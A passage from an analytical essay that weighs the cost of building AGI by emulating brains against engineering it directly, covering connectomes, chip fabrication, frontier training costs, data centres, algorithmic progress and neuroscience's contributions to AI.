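A connectome gives only indirect evidence of how strongly one neuron affects another. For the worm, researchers have estimated a synapse's strength from the number of slices it extends across. Electron microscope images also show little about chemistry, such as which signalling molecule a synapse releases, which receptors receive it and which ion channels determine how excitable the neuron is. Expansion microscopy can provide some of this chemical information, because stains can mark particular proteins in the enlarged tissue.

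The learning rules, which determine how synapses change with experience, are harder to recover because a map of dead tissue records the state of the synapses at only one moment. To find these rules, researchers need to watch living synapses change or compare many brains with different experiences.

A map can still be very informative. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model of the fly's brain from a map of its wiring and data on which connections excite neurons and which inhibit them. When the group simulated sugar signals in the taste neurons, activity spread through the model much as it does in real flies. The model also reproduced feeding and grooming responses. But most of the model brain stayed inactive, and the model did not fly, court or learn.

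The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows how much work can remain after a nervous system has been mapped. Researchers published the connectome, or wiring map, of its about 300 neurons in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing cells by hand on printed photographs. Nearly 40 years later, Zanichelli and colleagues could find no simulation that reproduces the worm's full behaviour. OpenWorm, an open project that started in 2011, has produced basic crawling. BAAIWorm, from 2024, connects 136 detailed neurons to a simulated body, which moves in a realistic zigzag towards food. Researchers could check its neuron models against electrical recordings from only five cells.

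The worm's wiring map omits much of how its neurons communicate. In 2023 Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. The worm has more than 300 of these neuropeptides, and no simulation includes them. Two worms of the same age can also differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections.

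Critics of brain emulation often cite the worm as proof that maps are of little use. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record from. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second while it crawls, and the best recordings cover about half its neurons for a few minutes. His explanation is plausible and makes the failure less discouraging for emulation in principle, but it doesn't reduce the cost, because larger brains need the same kind of recordings and researchers are even further from having them.

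### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

More data would help only if researchers could make sense of it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this on a system that people already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. It was used in the Apple I, and a close relative was used in the Atari games console. They simulated the chip so that they could record or switch off any of its about 3,500 transistors. The "behaviours" they studied were three games it ran, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

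They then analysed the chip as neuroscientists analyse brains. The methods found real structure but did not reveal how the processor works. Disabling one transistor at a time, as researchers study damage to part of the brain, often made no difference or stopped every game, but some transistors stopped only one game when disabled. These performed simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that happened to matter in that game, but a naive researcher would conclude that the ones needed only for *Donkey Kong* were *Donkey Kong* transistors. The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A method that looks for shared patterns in the activity of many parts detected the chip's clock signal, but only someone who already knew about clocks would have recognised it.

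Jonas and Kording used their chip experiment to challenge the popular belief that neuroscience mainly lacks data. They had perfect data on the chip, and it was not enough. However, differences between brains and chips limit the comparison. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that a chip has modules arranged in a hierarchy and that nobody knows whether the brain does. A brain also keeps working when single neurons die, whereas one dead transistor can crash a processor, so methods that suit a brain may do badly on a chip. Jonas and Kording also claim only that the methods fail when researchers use them naively. A researcher who suspected that the chip did arithmetic could have looked for an adder. But this means that neuroscientists need good ideas about what the brain computes before they can interpret their data, and nobody knows how to get such ideas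 by spending money.

Enthusiasts made the simulation used in the experiment by photographing a real chip, tracing its wires and transistors, and running the resulting model, which played the games. They could copy the chip part by part without consulting its original design because they knew exactly how a transistor behaves.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Whole brain emulation would apply the same approach to a brain. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a roadmap for doing this by scanning a brain, converting the scan into a model and running the model. Nearly all of this was theoretical at the time.

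By 2025 researchers had complete maps of worm and fly brains, and could record neural activity at about a hundred times the earlier rate. But Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, let alone every spike. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. They also report that nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs, and that the problem of working out a neuron's function from its structure remains unsolved. Emulation therefore requires some understanding of the brain, at the level of cells.

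Computing power is a smaller obstacle, as Carlsmith's estimates suggest. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion simple neurons, about as many as a human brain has, at 1/120 of natural speed. The simulation reproduced very little of the brain's structure, because the researchers had to guess the wiring from a brain scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron about 600 synapses, at most a fifth of the real number.

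Schons, who thought brain emulation was absurd in 2023, has since made the most specific estimates of its future costs, though they are informed guesses. In 2026 he estimated that a good emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young zebrafish's, would take three to eight years and cost about $100 million. If that works, he expects a mouse emulation to cost about $1 billion in the 2030s and a human one to cost tens of billions by the late 2040s. He says his costs could easily be ten times too low and his date for a human emulation 20 to 50 years too early. His costs also assume that prices will keep falling, since he estimates that mapping the human brain's wiring alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices.

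To count as AGI, an emulation also needs the brain's learning rules. A copy with fixed synapses might talk sensibly for a few minutes, but it could not learn an unfamiliar task and remember it the next day.

### Learning rules and learned content

Steven Byrnes's hardware estimate assumes that somebody will find the brain's learning algorithm, and he thinks researchers can do this long before they understand the brain. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he separates how a circuit works from the useful thing it does. Evolution can use any physical effect that helps, so the workings may be hopelessly complicated. But he argues that the useful part must help the animal in a way that people can describe, and therefore program.

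His best example is a group of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach rhythms of crabs and lobsters. Researchers have known its connections for decades and still can't fully explain how it works. But its output is a rhythm that a programmer can produce in one line of code. He also describes a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit. The circuit needed only 37 logic gates, partly because it used stray electrical effects. It behaved differently on supposedly identical chips, and an engineer who wanted the same function would not copy it.

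Byrnes argues that the main principles of human intelligence may be easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm. Some detail of a worm's neurons may help only in a situation that arises once in five generations, which nobody could guess by looking at it. Human intelligence, by contrast, consists of abilities that people can name, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool. A reader objected that he meant different things by "understanding" in the two cases. Byrnes agreed and said this was his point, because explaining how a nervous system produces a particular set of abilities is feasible, but explaining everything it does for survival is not. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks most instincts reside, than about the neocortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning machine.

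In later writing he applies the idea to learning. An adult's cortex contains decades of knowledge about faces, grammar and the way to the shops, and a full account of the brain would have to explain how it stores all of that. The builder of an AGI would need only the rules by which the cortex learned it, because the machine could then learn for itself. Artificial networks already work this way. The program that trains a language model can be a few hundred lines long, and engineers can build the model even though researchers can only partly interpret the billions of numbers it contains. The small size of the genome also gives the idea some support, since the genome has to hold the learning rules but has no room for what a person learns in a lifetime.

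Byrnes's argument is weakest at the step from describing a function to programming it. A rhythm is easy to program because almost any method of producing one is fast enough. Byrnes describes the neocortex as a machine that predicts its inputs and chooses actions that bring rewards, but AIXI also fits that description and no computer can run it. The description leaves out the algorithmic level, which is how the brain does this *efficiently*, and Byrnes's argument gives no reason to think that this method is simple to find. The genome doesn't show that it is simple to find either, because 6 billion bits are far too many to search blindly.

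Byrnes can reply that researchers don't search blindly, because they know psychology and a good deal about the brain's large-scale structure, and they can test a proposed algorithm by running it. He calls his expectation of AGI within a few decades a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling", and acknowledges that many neuroscientists think understanding the human brain will take centuries. If he is right, the brain-first route could cost far less than a human connectome, since the decisive step would be a good idea rather than a larger map. However, nobody can estimate the cost of finding that idea the way they can estimate the cost of a connectome from a price per neuron.

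## What has it taken to make the chips and train the largest AI systems?

The third premise of the argument for a cheap theory is that engineering is expensive. People know more about these costs than about those of a brain-first route, because companies sell the chips, pay the electricity bills and publish accounts. But most of the money served several purposes, so finding the part that went towards intelligence takes some care.

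### How a fab makes a chip

The chips that train AI models are about the size of a large postage stamp and contain tens of billions of transistors, the switches that do the arithmetic. A chip factory, or fab, builds the chips in layers on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across.

1. Machines coat the wafer with a thin film of material, and then with a chemical that reacts to light.
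2. A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer onto the wafer, over and over, until it has covered the disc.
3. A liquid washes away the parts of the chemical that the light has changed, and an etching machine removes the film underneath them. Other machines may fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts.
4. The fab repeats these steps for dozens of layers, which takes about three months.
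5. Workers test the chips, cut up the wafer and package the good chips with memory.

Printing the finest patterns on chips requires extreme ultraviolet light, which has about a fourteenth of the wavelength used by the previous generation of machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that use it. Each machine produces the light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second with a laser, and directs it with mirrors because a glass lens would absorb it. A machine costs about $200 million, and the newest model nearly $400 million.

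A leading-edge chip factory costs more than $20 billion. In 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, put the price of three factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. It has since expanded its plans there to $265 billion, according to the investment-research firm Morningstar.

TSMC makes more than 90% of the advanced logic chips in AI servers, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, so its investment is a fair measure of what it takes to stay at the leading edge. It planned to invest $40–42 billion in 2025, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. In July 2026 it raised its 2026 budget to $60–64 billion. *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that 70–80% of this is for leading-edge processes and another 10–20% is for packaging, testing,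 masks and similar work. The company is trying to build and equip about 20 fabs at once, up from four or five in the past, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

Research costs about as much again. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, counted about $59 billion of research spending by American chip companies in 2023. This total leaves out TSMC, Samsung and ASML, which are not American.

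### Why no AI project has paid for this alone

For most of the chip industry's history, customers wanted chips for radios, missiles, office computers, games and phones. Smartphones still brought in about half of TSMC's revenue in 2019. The graphics processors that now train language models were first made to draw video games. Gamers had already paid to develop the cards that researchers at the University of Toronto used in 2012 to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom. The researchers used two cards, which cost about $500 each.

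ASML spent more than €6 billion over about 17 years developing extreme ultraviolet lithography machines before chipmakers could use them in volume production. In 2012, the competitors Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to put a total of €1.38 billion into ASML's research because none of them wanted to pay for it alone.

AI companies are now the main reason for new investment. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, a category that includes more than AI, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue and smartphones 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. AI developers still share the fabs with other buyers, since TSMC also makes chips for Apple, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

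The price of a chip is also a poor guide to what it cost to make. Khan and Mann estimated in *AI Chips* (2020) that TSMC charged about $17,000 for a wafer of the 5-nanometre generation. About 60 of Nvidia's H100 processors fit on such a wafer, so the finished silicon for each costs less than $300. Memory and packaging add a few thousand dollars. Nvidia has sold the H100 for $25,000 or more, and the difference covers design and software and leaves a large profit. Part of what AI developers report spending on computing therefore goes to Nvidia's shareholders as profit, which would shrink if fewer buyers were competing for its chips.

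### Watson

IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, is an early system whose resources are well documented. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci et al., 2010) describes a core team of about 20 researchers who had by then worked on it for three years. The final machine had 90 servers with 2,880 processor cores and 16 terabytes of memory. An early version took two hours to answer a question on a single processor. Spreading the work over the whole machine cut that to about three seconds.

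An IBM engineer estimated that the hardware cost about $3 million. Twenty people working for four years at an assumed $250,000 a year each would have cost another $20 million. IBM probably spent more, since other staff and several universities helped, but the people clearly cost more than the computer.

Watson ran at about $8\times10^{13}$ FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. So by 2011 a company could already buy roughly enough speed to match the brain, on the lower estimates, for a few million dollars. But Watson lacked a general way to learn. Its team combined more than 100 separate techniques for analysing questions, finding candidate answers and scoring the evidence, and the machine learned from old questions how much weight to give each score. This worked for quiz questions but was hard to adapt. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million trying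 to make Watson recommend cancer treatments, then dropped the project.

In online debates about AI risk, one sceptic said that Watson couldn't even parse English and only looked for concepts that appeared close together in a vast amount of text. Watson did in fact parse its questions, but the sceptic's main point was that it taught nobody how intelligence works. Another participant replied that a builder of racing engines may know very little thermodynamics, but that he would still rather drive a car with that builder's engine than with one designed by a roomful of physicists. Later developments favour the second view when it comes to building things. The engineers who trained the large language models did not first explain intelligence, and they spent far more than IBM did.

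### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that OpenAI used about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Watson's computer would have needed about 8,000 years to do that much arithmetic. Training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4.

These are outsiders' estimates, because neither company has published the figure. There are two main ways to make them. One is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the length of the training run. The other uses a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations for every active parameter (a number that training adjusts and the model uses for a given word) and every token, or word fragment, of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek published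 both quantities for its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024:

$$6\times(3.7\times10^{10}\ \text{parameters})\times(1.48\times10^{13}\ \text{tokens})\approx3.3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

DeepSeek put the cost of this training run at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many newspapers reported this as the cost of developing the model, but DeepSeek had said the figure excluded its earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries.

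*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates a fuller set of costs for GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and two earlier models. It includes the computation for experiments as well as for the final training run, and spreads the price of the hardware over its useful life.

| Part of the cost | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Research staff, including their shares in the company | 29–49% |
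| AI chips | 23–32% |
| Other server parts | 15–22% |
| Network connecting the servers | 9–13% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

Staff and chips each cost tens of millions of dollars for the largest of these models. Energy was a surprisingly small part of the cost, and this still seems true of larger models. Epoch AI estimates that the final training of Grok 4 cost about $490 million and used about 310 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would have cost $25 million, or 5% of the total. The brain's low power use, 20 watts, is therefore a much bigger advantage in energy than in money.

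The final training run is also only a small part of what developers spend on computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $2 billion on running models for users and $5 billion on research and training. The final training runs of the models it released, mainly GPT-4.5, probably cost less than $1 billion. Most of the remaining research and training money paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released. The publicly quoted cost of a model usually covers only the final run and leaves out this other work, which costs several times as much.

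### Research and service

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since published more detailed accounts because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides the total as follows.

| Use of computing | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
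|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Tom's Hardware estimated the figures in the second and third rows, but the cost of serving paying customers comes from Anthropic. About two-thirds of the computing in 2026 went on something other than serving users. Not all of that is research, since "internal use" includes employees who use Claude for everyday work. Even so, research and training cost more than serving users, and their cost has grown faster.

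Serving customers cost much less. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the same six months and spent about 15% of it on computing for paying customers. This roughly fits the distinction between discovery cost and running cost, except that AI companies never finish paying for discovery, because a competitor's better model can make an old one unattractive within months and they have to start on the next one.

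Customers now cover most of this spending at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. But Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, when its revenue rose to $17.0 billion and it spent $5 billion on short-term computing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. OpenAI's revenue covered much less of its costs in 2025, when it reportedly had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes these figures from a leaked financial statement that the Financial Times verified.

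Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has purchase commitments and leases of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Much of this is due over many years, some as late as 2045, and Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts. But $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, more than TSMC's whole investment budget for 2026.

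By that comparison, one AI company could perhaps now pay for a year of leading-edge chipmaking by itself. But Anthropic's money has to cover buildings, electricity, memory and other companies' profits as well as silicon, and even $70 billion would not buy a newcomer the experience that TSMC and its suppliers have accumulated since the 1980s.

### The largest data centres

AI developers train their models in data centres, whose size is usually measured by the electrical power their computers can draw. By November 2026 the largest was a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The next largest were Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800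 megawatts on average.

Colossus 2 was the largest in early September, at the same 946 megawatts, and the record has risen by about 10% since then. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and cooling equipment, and expects about one in five to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. New Carlisle's lead over Colossus 2 is well within that margin. The upward trend is much less doubtful. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

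Computing capacity has grown faster than this because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was equal to about 80,000 H100 processors. At that rate it would now equal more than a million. OpenAI is thought to have taken about three months to train GPT-4. A million H100s running at 40% of full speed could repeat that training in about 14 hours, and Grok 4's in about two weeks. In practice, companies divide their data centres among many jobs, so few training runs get a whole site.

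Sites like these cost tens of billions of dollars to build, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Electricity costs much less. If New Carlisle ran at full power all year, and cooling and other losses added a fifth, it would use about 11 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $650 million at 6 cents each. Getting enough power is still a serious problem for the companies, mainly because new power stations and grid connections take years.

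### Capital spending in late 2026

Most of the money for data centres comes from four companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned investment for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. Most of this spending is on chips and data centres, but the totals also include some things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

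Unlike data-centre power, these plans have not risen since early October. The top of the range was $745 billion in July, and it fell slightly at the end of October because Microsoft expected some late deliveries. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC also kept its 2026 budget unchanged on 15 October, even though it raised its sales forecast. Actual spending is still rising. The four companies invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

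Google, Meta and Amazon may find it hard to keep spending at this rate. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that together they had $36.4 billion left over after investment in the third quarter of 2025 but were $45.2 billion short a year later. The companies have started to borrow and sell securities to make up the difference, so their future spending depends partly on investors.

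Only part of the $740 billion a year is the cost of searching for AGI. Much of it pays for equipment to serve customers, some of which the companies would build even if they were sure that no better model would ever appear. The equipment also keeps some of its value if a particular research project fails. Outsiders can only estimate how much is spent on discovery, because the same chips can be used to train models and to answer customers' questions. Dividing such costs between the routes to AGI is a further problem.

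### Doing the same with less

These figures are what developers paid using the methods of the time. Better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given result, and researchers call this reduction *algorithmic progress*. They measure it by choosing a level of performance, such as a certain error rate at predicting text, and comparing how much computation it took to train models from different years to that level.

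In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that matching AlexNet at recognising images took 44 times less computation than in 2012, a halving about every 16 months. Language models have improved faster. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that it was falling fourfold each year, or halving every six months.

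Small differences in the rate soon make a large difference to the savings. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in 2022. If the computation needed for a given result has halved every eight months, matching GPT-4 four years later takes $2^6=64$ times less, or about $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP. The saving is only about 11 times if each halving takes 14 months, and nearly 800 times if it takes five. Grok 4's training cost about one dollar for every $10^{18}$ FLOP. At that price, a final run that matches GPT-4 would now cost about $300,000 on the central estimate of eight months, with a range of $26,000 to $2 million. DeepSeek-V3 gives some support to a fast rate, since it did better than the original GPT-4 on most tests about two years later, with a sixth of the training compute. However, part of that improvement may have come from better data, or from training on text written by other models.

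A result that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to achieve first can cost a small company very little to repeat a few years later. For anyone who hopes for cheap AGI, this is the best news in the engineering figures. But the savings apply to repeating a known result, and AI companies have mostly found them through the expensive experiments that make up much of their computing bills.

A cheap project might also have missed much of this progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed individual improvements from small models to measure how much each contributed. These improvements, together with others from published research, explained less than a 100-fold gain, or about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the remaining gain came from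 replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, with transformers. The advantage of transformers grows with the amount of computation, so it is enormous in the largest models but modest in small ones. Comparing the two on a desktop computer in 2017 would have given little reason to expect such a large gain.

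## How much did working AI take from neuroscience?

Transformers are artificial neural networks, and their basic unit descends from a 1943 model of a nerve cell. If neuroscience also supplied the other main ideas in working AI, the cost of the engineering-first route should include part of the cost of neuroscience. People disagree about how much it supplied, partly because they count different things as borrowing. An engineer may copy a mechanism found in a brain, adapt an idea from experiments on animal behaviour, or take only a new method's name from psychology.

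### The artificial neuron

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a neuron, or nerve cell, as a switch. Each input is on or off, and the neuron fires if the number of inputs that are on reaches a threshold. With two inputs, a threshold of 2 gives the logical function "and", because both have to be on, while a threshold of 1 gives "or". McCulloch and Pitts took two facts from biology, that a neuron either fires or doesn't and that it combines many inputs. They left out almost everything else about the neuron, and their networks could not learn.

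The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added learning in 1958 with his perceptron. It gives each input a weight, adds up the weights of the active inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. After a wrong answer, it adjusts the weights of the active inputs. Suppose a perceptron with a threshold of 1 and two weights of 0.4 is learning "and", which means firing only when both inputs are on. With both on, the total is 0.8 and it doesn't fire, so it raises each weight by 0.2. The total is now 1.2 with both inputs on and 0.6 with only one, so it fires only when it should. The idea that learning changes the strength of connections came from psychologists and neuroscientists, but Rosenblatt devised this way of correcting errors himself.

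The units in a modern network still multiply, add and apply a simple nonlinear function. Real neurons can do more. Galois cites recent evidence that a single neuron can compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. One perceptron can't do this, so engineers use several. The simplified model of a neuron that they took from neuroscience has been good enough so far.

Some people trace the influence of neuroscience back to the design of computers themselves. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) point out that the mathematician John von Neumann drew on what he knew of the brain when he designed the standard computer architecture in the 1940s. But other kinds of software run on that architecture too, so its origins are little evidence of what AI in particular needed from neuroscience.

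### From a cat's visual cortex to image recognition

Neuroscience made a more specific contribution to computer vision. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, while complex cells responded to an edge at a particular angle anywhere in a small area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell combines signals from several simple cells.

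In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into a network called the Neocognitron. One layer detects small patterns at every position, the next responds if a pattern occurs anywhere nearby, and later layers do the same with combinations of patterns. The network can therefore recognise a handwritten digit that is shifted slightly to one side.

Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, have the same layout. They slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and often keep only the largest result in each neighbourhood, roughly as a complex cell does. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) traces this step directly to recordings from single cells in the visual cortex.

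But engineers gave these networks a feature that brains probably lack. A three-by-three filter uses the same nine weights at every position, whereas separate weights for each position in a 100-by-100-pixel image would number more than 86,000. Nobody knows how thousands of separate synapses could keep exactly the same strength. Engineers also changed how the networks learned. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits using backpropagation, a method based on calculus.

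About half a century passed between the cat experiments and AlexNet's success in 2012. Zador and colleagues suggest that the delay arose because few people were trained in both fields. Faster chips and large collections of labelled photographs probably mattered more, since convolutional networks had existed for more than 20 years by 2012. Hubel and Wiesel's original discovery also cost little compared with modern brain programmes, because it required patient work with electrodes and cats but no connectome.

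### Learning from rewards

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, is one of the main methods by which machines learn from rewards. The learner predicts how much reward will follow from its present situation $s$, takes a step and compares its prediction with what it now expects:

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the old prediction, $r$ is the reward just received, and $V(s')$ is the prediction from the new situation. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. If $\delta$ is positive, the outcome was better than expected, and the learner raises $V(s)$.

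Suppose a light always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, and $\gamma$ is 1. The value of the light gradually rises from 0 to 1. An experimenter then plays a tone before the light and withholds the juice. When the light first follows the tone, $\delta=0+1-0=1$, so the tone gains value even though juice has never followed it. Animals also learn this way, which psychologists call second-order conditioning. Hassabis and colleagues say this effect was particularly relevant to Sutton and Barto's work.

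Sutton published the general method in 1988, and the match with the brain came later. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which release a chemical involved in motivation and learning. These neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a signal predicted the juice, they fired at the signal instead, and they fired less than usual if the juice failed to arrive. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this pattern closely resembles $\delta$.

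So the algorithm drew on experiments on behaviour, but not on recordings of dopamine neurons. Hassabis and colleagues count it as a contribution from neuroscience because they use the word in its widest sense, which includes psychology. The difference matters for cost because researchers can study animal behaviour without opening the skull. This success is therefore evidence for the value of knowing the brain's function, which is much cheaper to study than its wiring.

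*Experience replay* is another of their examples. In 2015 DeepMind described a program that learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score. It stored its experiences and trained only on random samples of them. If it had trained on them in order, long series of similar frames could have made the network overwrite what it had learned earlier. Hassabis and colleagues say the method came directly from a theory of memory in which the hippocampus records single experiences quickly and replays them during rest, so that the slower neocortex can learn from them gradually.

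The dates make it less clear that experience replay came from neuroscience. Long-Ji Lin used it in simulated robots in 1992, because throwing an experience away after one use is wasteful, and the best-known version of the memory theory didn't appear until 1995. The theory may well have persuaded DeepMind to try the method again, but engineers had already found it for practical reasons.

Dropout has a similarly mixed history. It switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* compares this with the occasional misfiring of neurons, and Hassabis and colleagues also credit biology. But Geoffrey Hinton, who led the work, has also said that the idea came to him at his bank, where the tellers kept changing. He supposed that moving them around made it harder for them to conspire in a fraud. An inventor can draw one idea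 from several sources, so an anecdote about one source is weak evidence that the invention depended on that source.

### What came from other fields

Backpropagation determines how to change the weights in a many-layered network after an error. In a chain of two units with an input of 1 and weights of 2 and 3, the output is $1\times2\times3=6$. If the right answer is 5, both weights should fall, by amounts that depend on how strongly each affects the output. Raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, because the second weight multiplies the change by 3, while raising the second by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02. Backpropagation finds these effects by working backwards from the output with the chain rule of calculus, and can do so for billions of weights at once.

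Control engineers used calculations related to backpropagation in the early 1960s to find the best flight paths for rockets and aircraft. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in 1974. Hassabis and colleagues stress that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to see what it meant for understanding intelligence. Those researchers deserve credit for that, but they did not get the method from studying the brain.

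What was known about the brain seemed to count against backpropagation. The right change to the first weight in the example depends on the second weight, which in a brain would be the strength of another synapse. Surya Ganguli, in Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018), explains that a real synapse can use only the information physically available to it, and that nobody knows how the brain solves this problem. In 1989 the biologist Francis Crick criticised backpropagation as biologically unrealistic. If engineers had abandoned it for that reason, they would have given up the method that now trains almost every large network.

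The transformer is a harder case, because its central operation is called *attention*. Hassabis and colleagues describe earlier networks that imitated human vision by examining one part of an image at a time, and they list machine translation among attention's successes. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who devised the translation method in 2014, has given a more ordinary account, recalling how his eyes moved between two texts when he did translation exercises at school. He said that Yoshua Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing of the paper.

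Attention in the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, works quite differently from human visual attention. People save effort by ignoring most of a scene, but in a standard transformer each word in a passage can draw on every other word, so 1,000 words require up to a million comparisons. The designers accepted this because a graphics chip can make the comparisons in parallel, whereas older networks had to read the words in order. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) likens the transformer's attention to the way context changes the response of cells in the visual cortex, but calls the transformer's version rather abstract. Such a loose resemblance doesn't show that anyone needed to know about those cells to invent the transformer's attention.

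Training a network to predict the next token comes from information theory and the statistics of language, and speech-recognition engineers were already using word prediction in the 1970s. The graphics chips came from video games. They are good at multiplying large blocks of numbers but poor at the sparse, irregular activity typical of neurons, which has influenced which ideas about the brain engineers can use. Jason Eshraghian, who designs brain-inspired chips, complains in Fellous and colleagues' report that good ideas from neuroscience get lost because they don't suit graphics chips.

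### Can anyone measure the influence?

Citations are an obvious measure of what AI took from other fields. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined papers from 1950 onwards in Microsoft's database of academic publications. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, but modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. A summary of the same work, *evolution of AI*, adds that AI researchers rely less and less on psychology and cognitive science.

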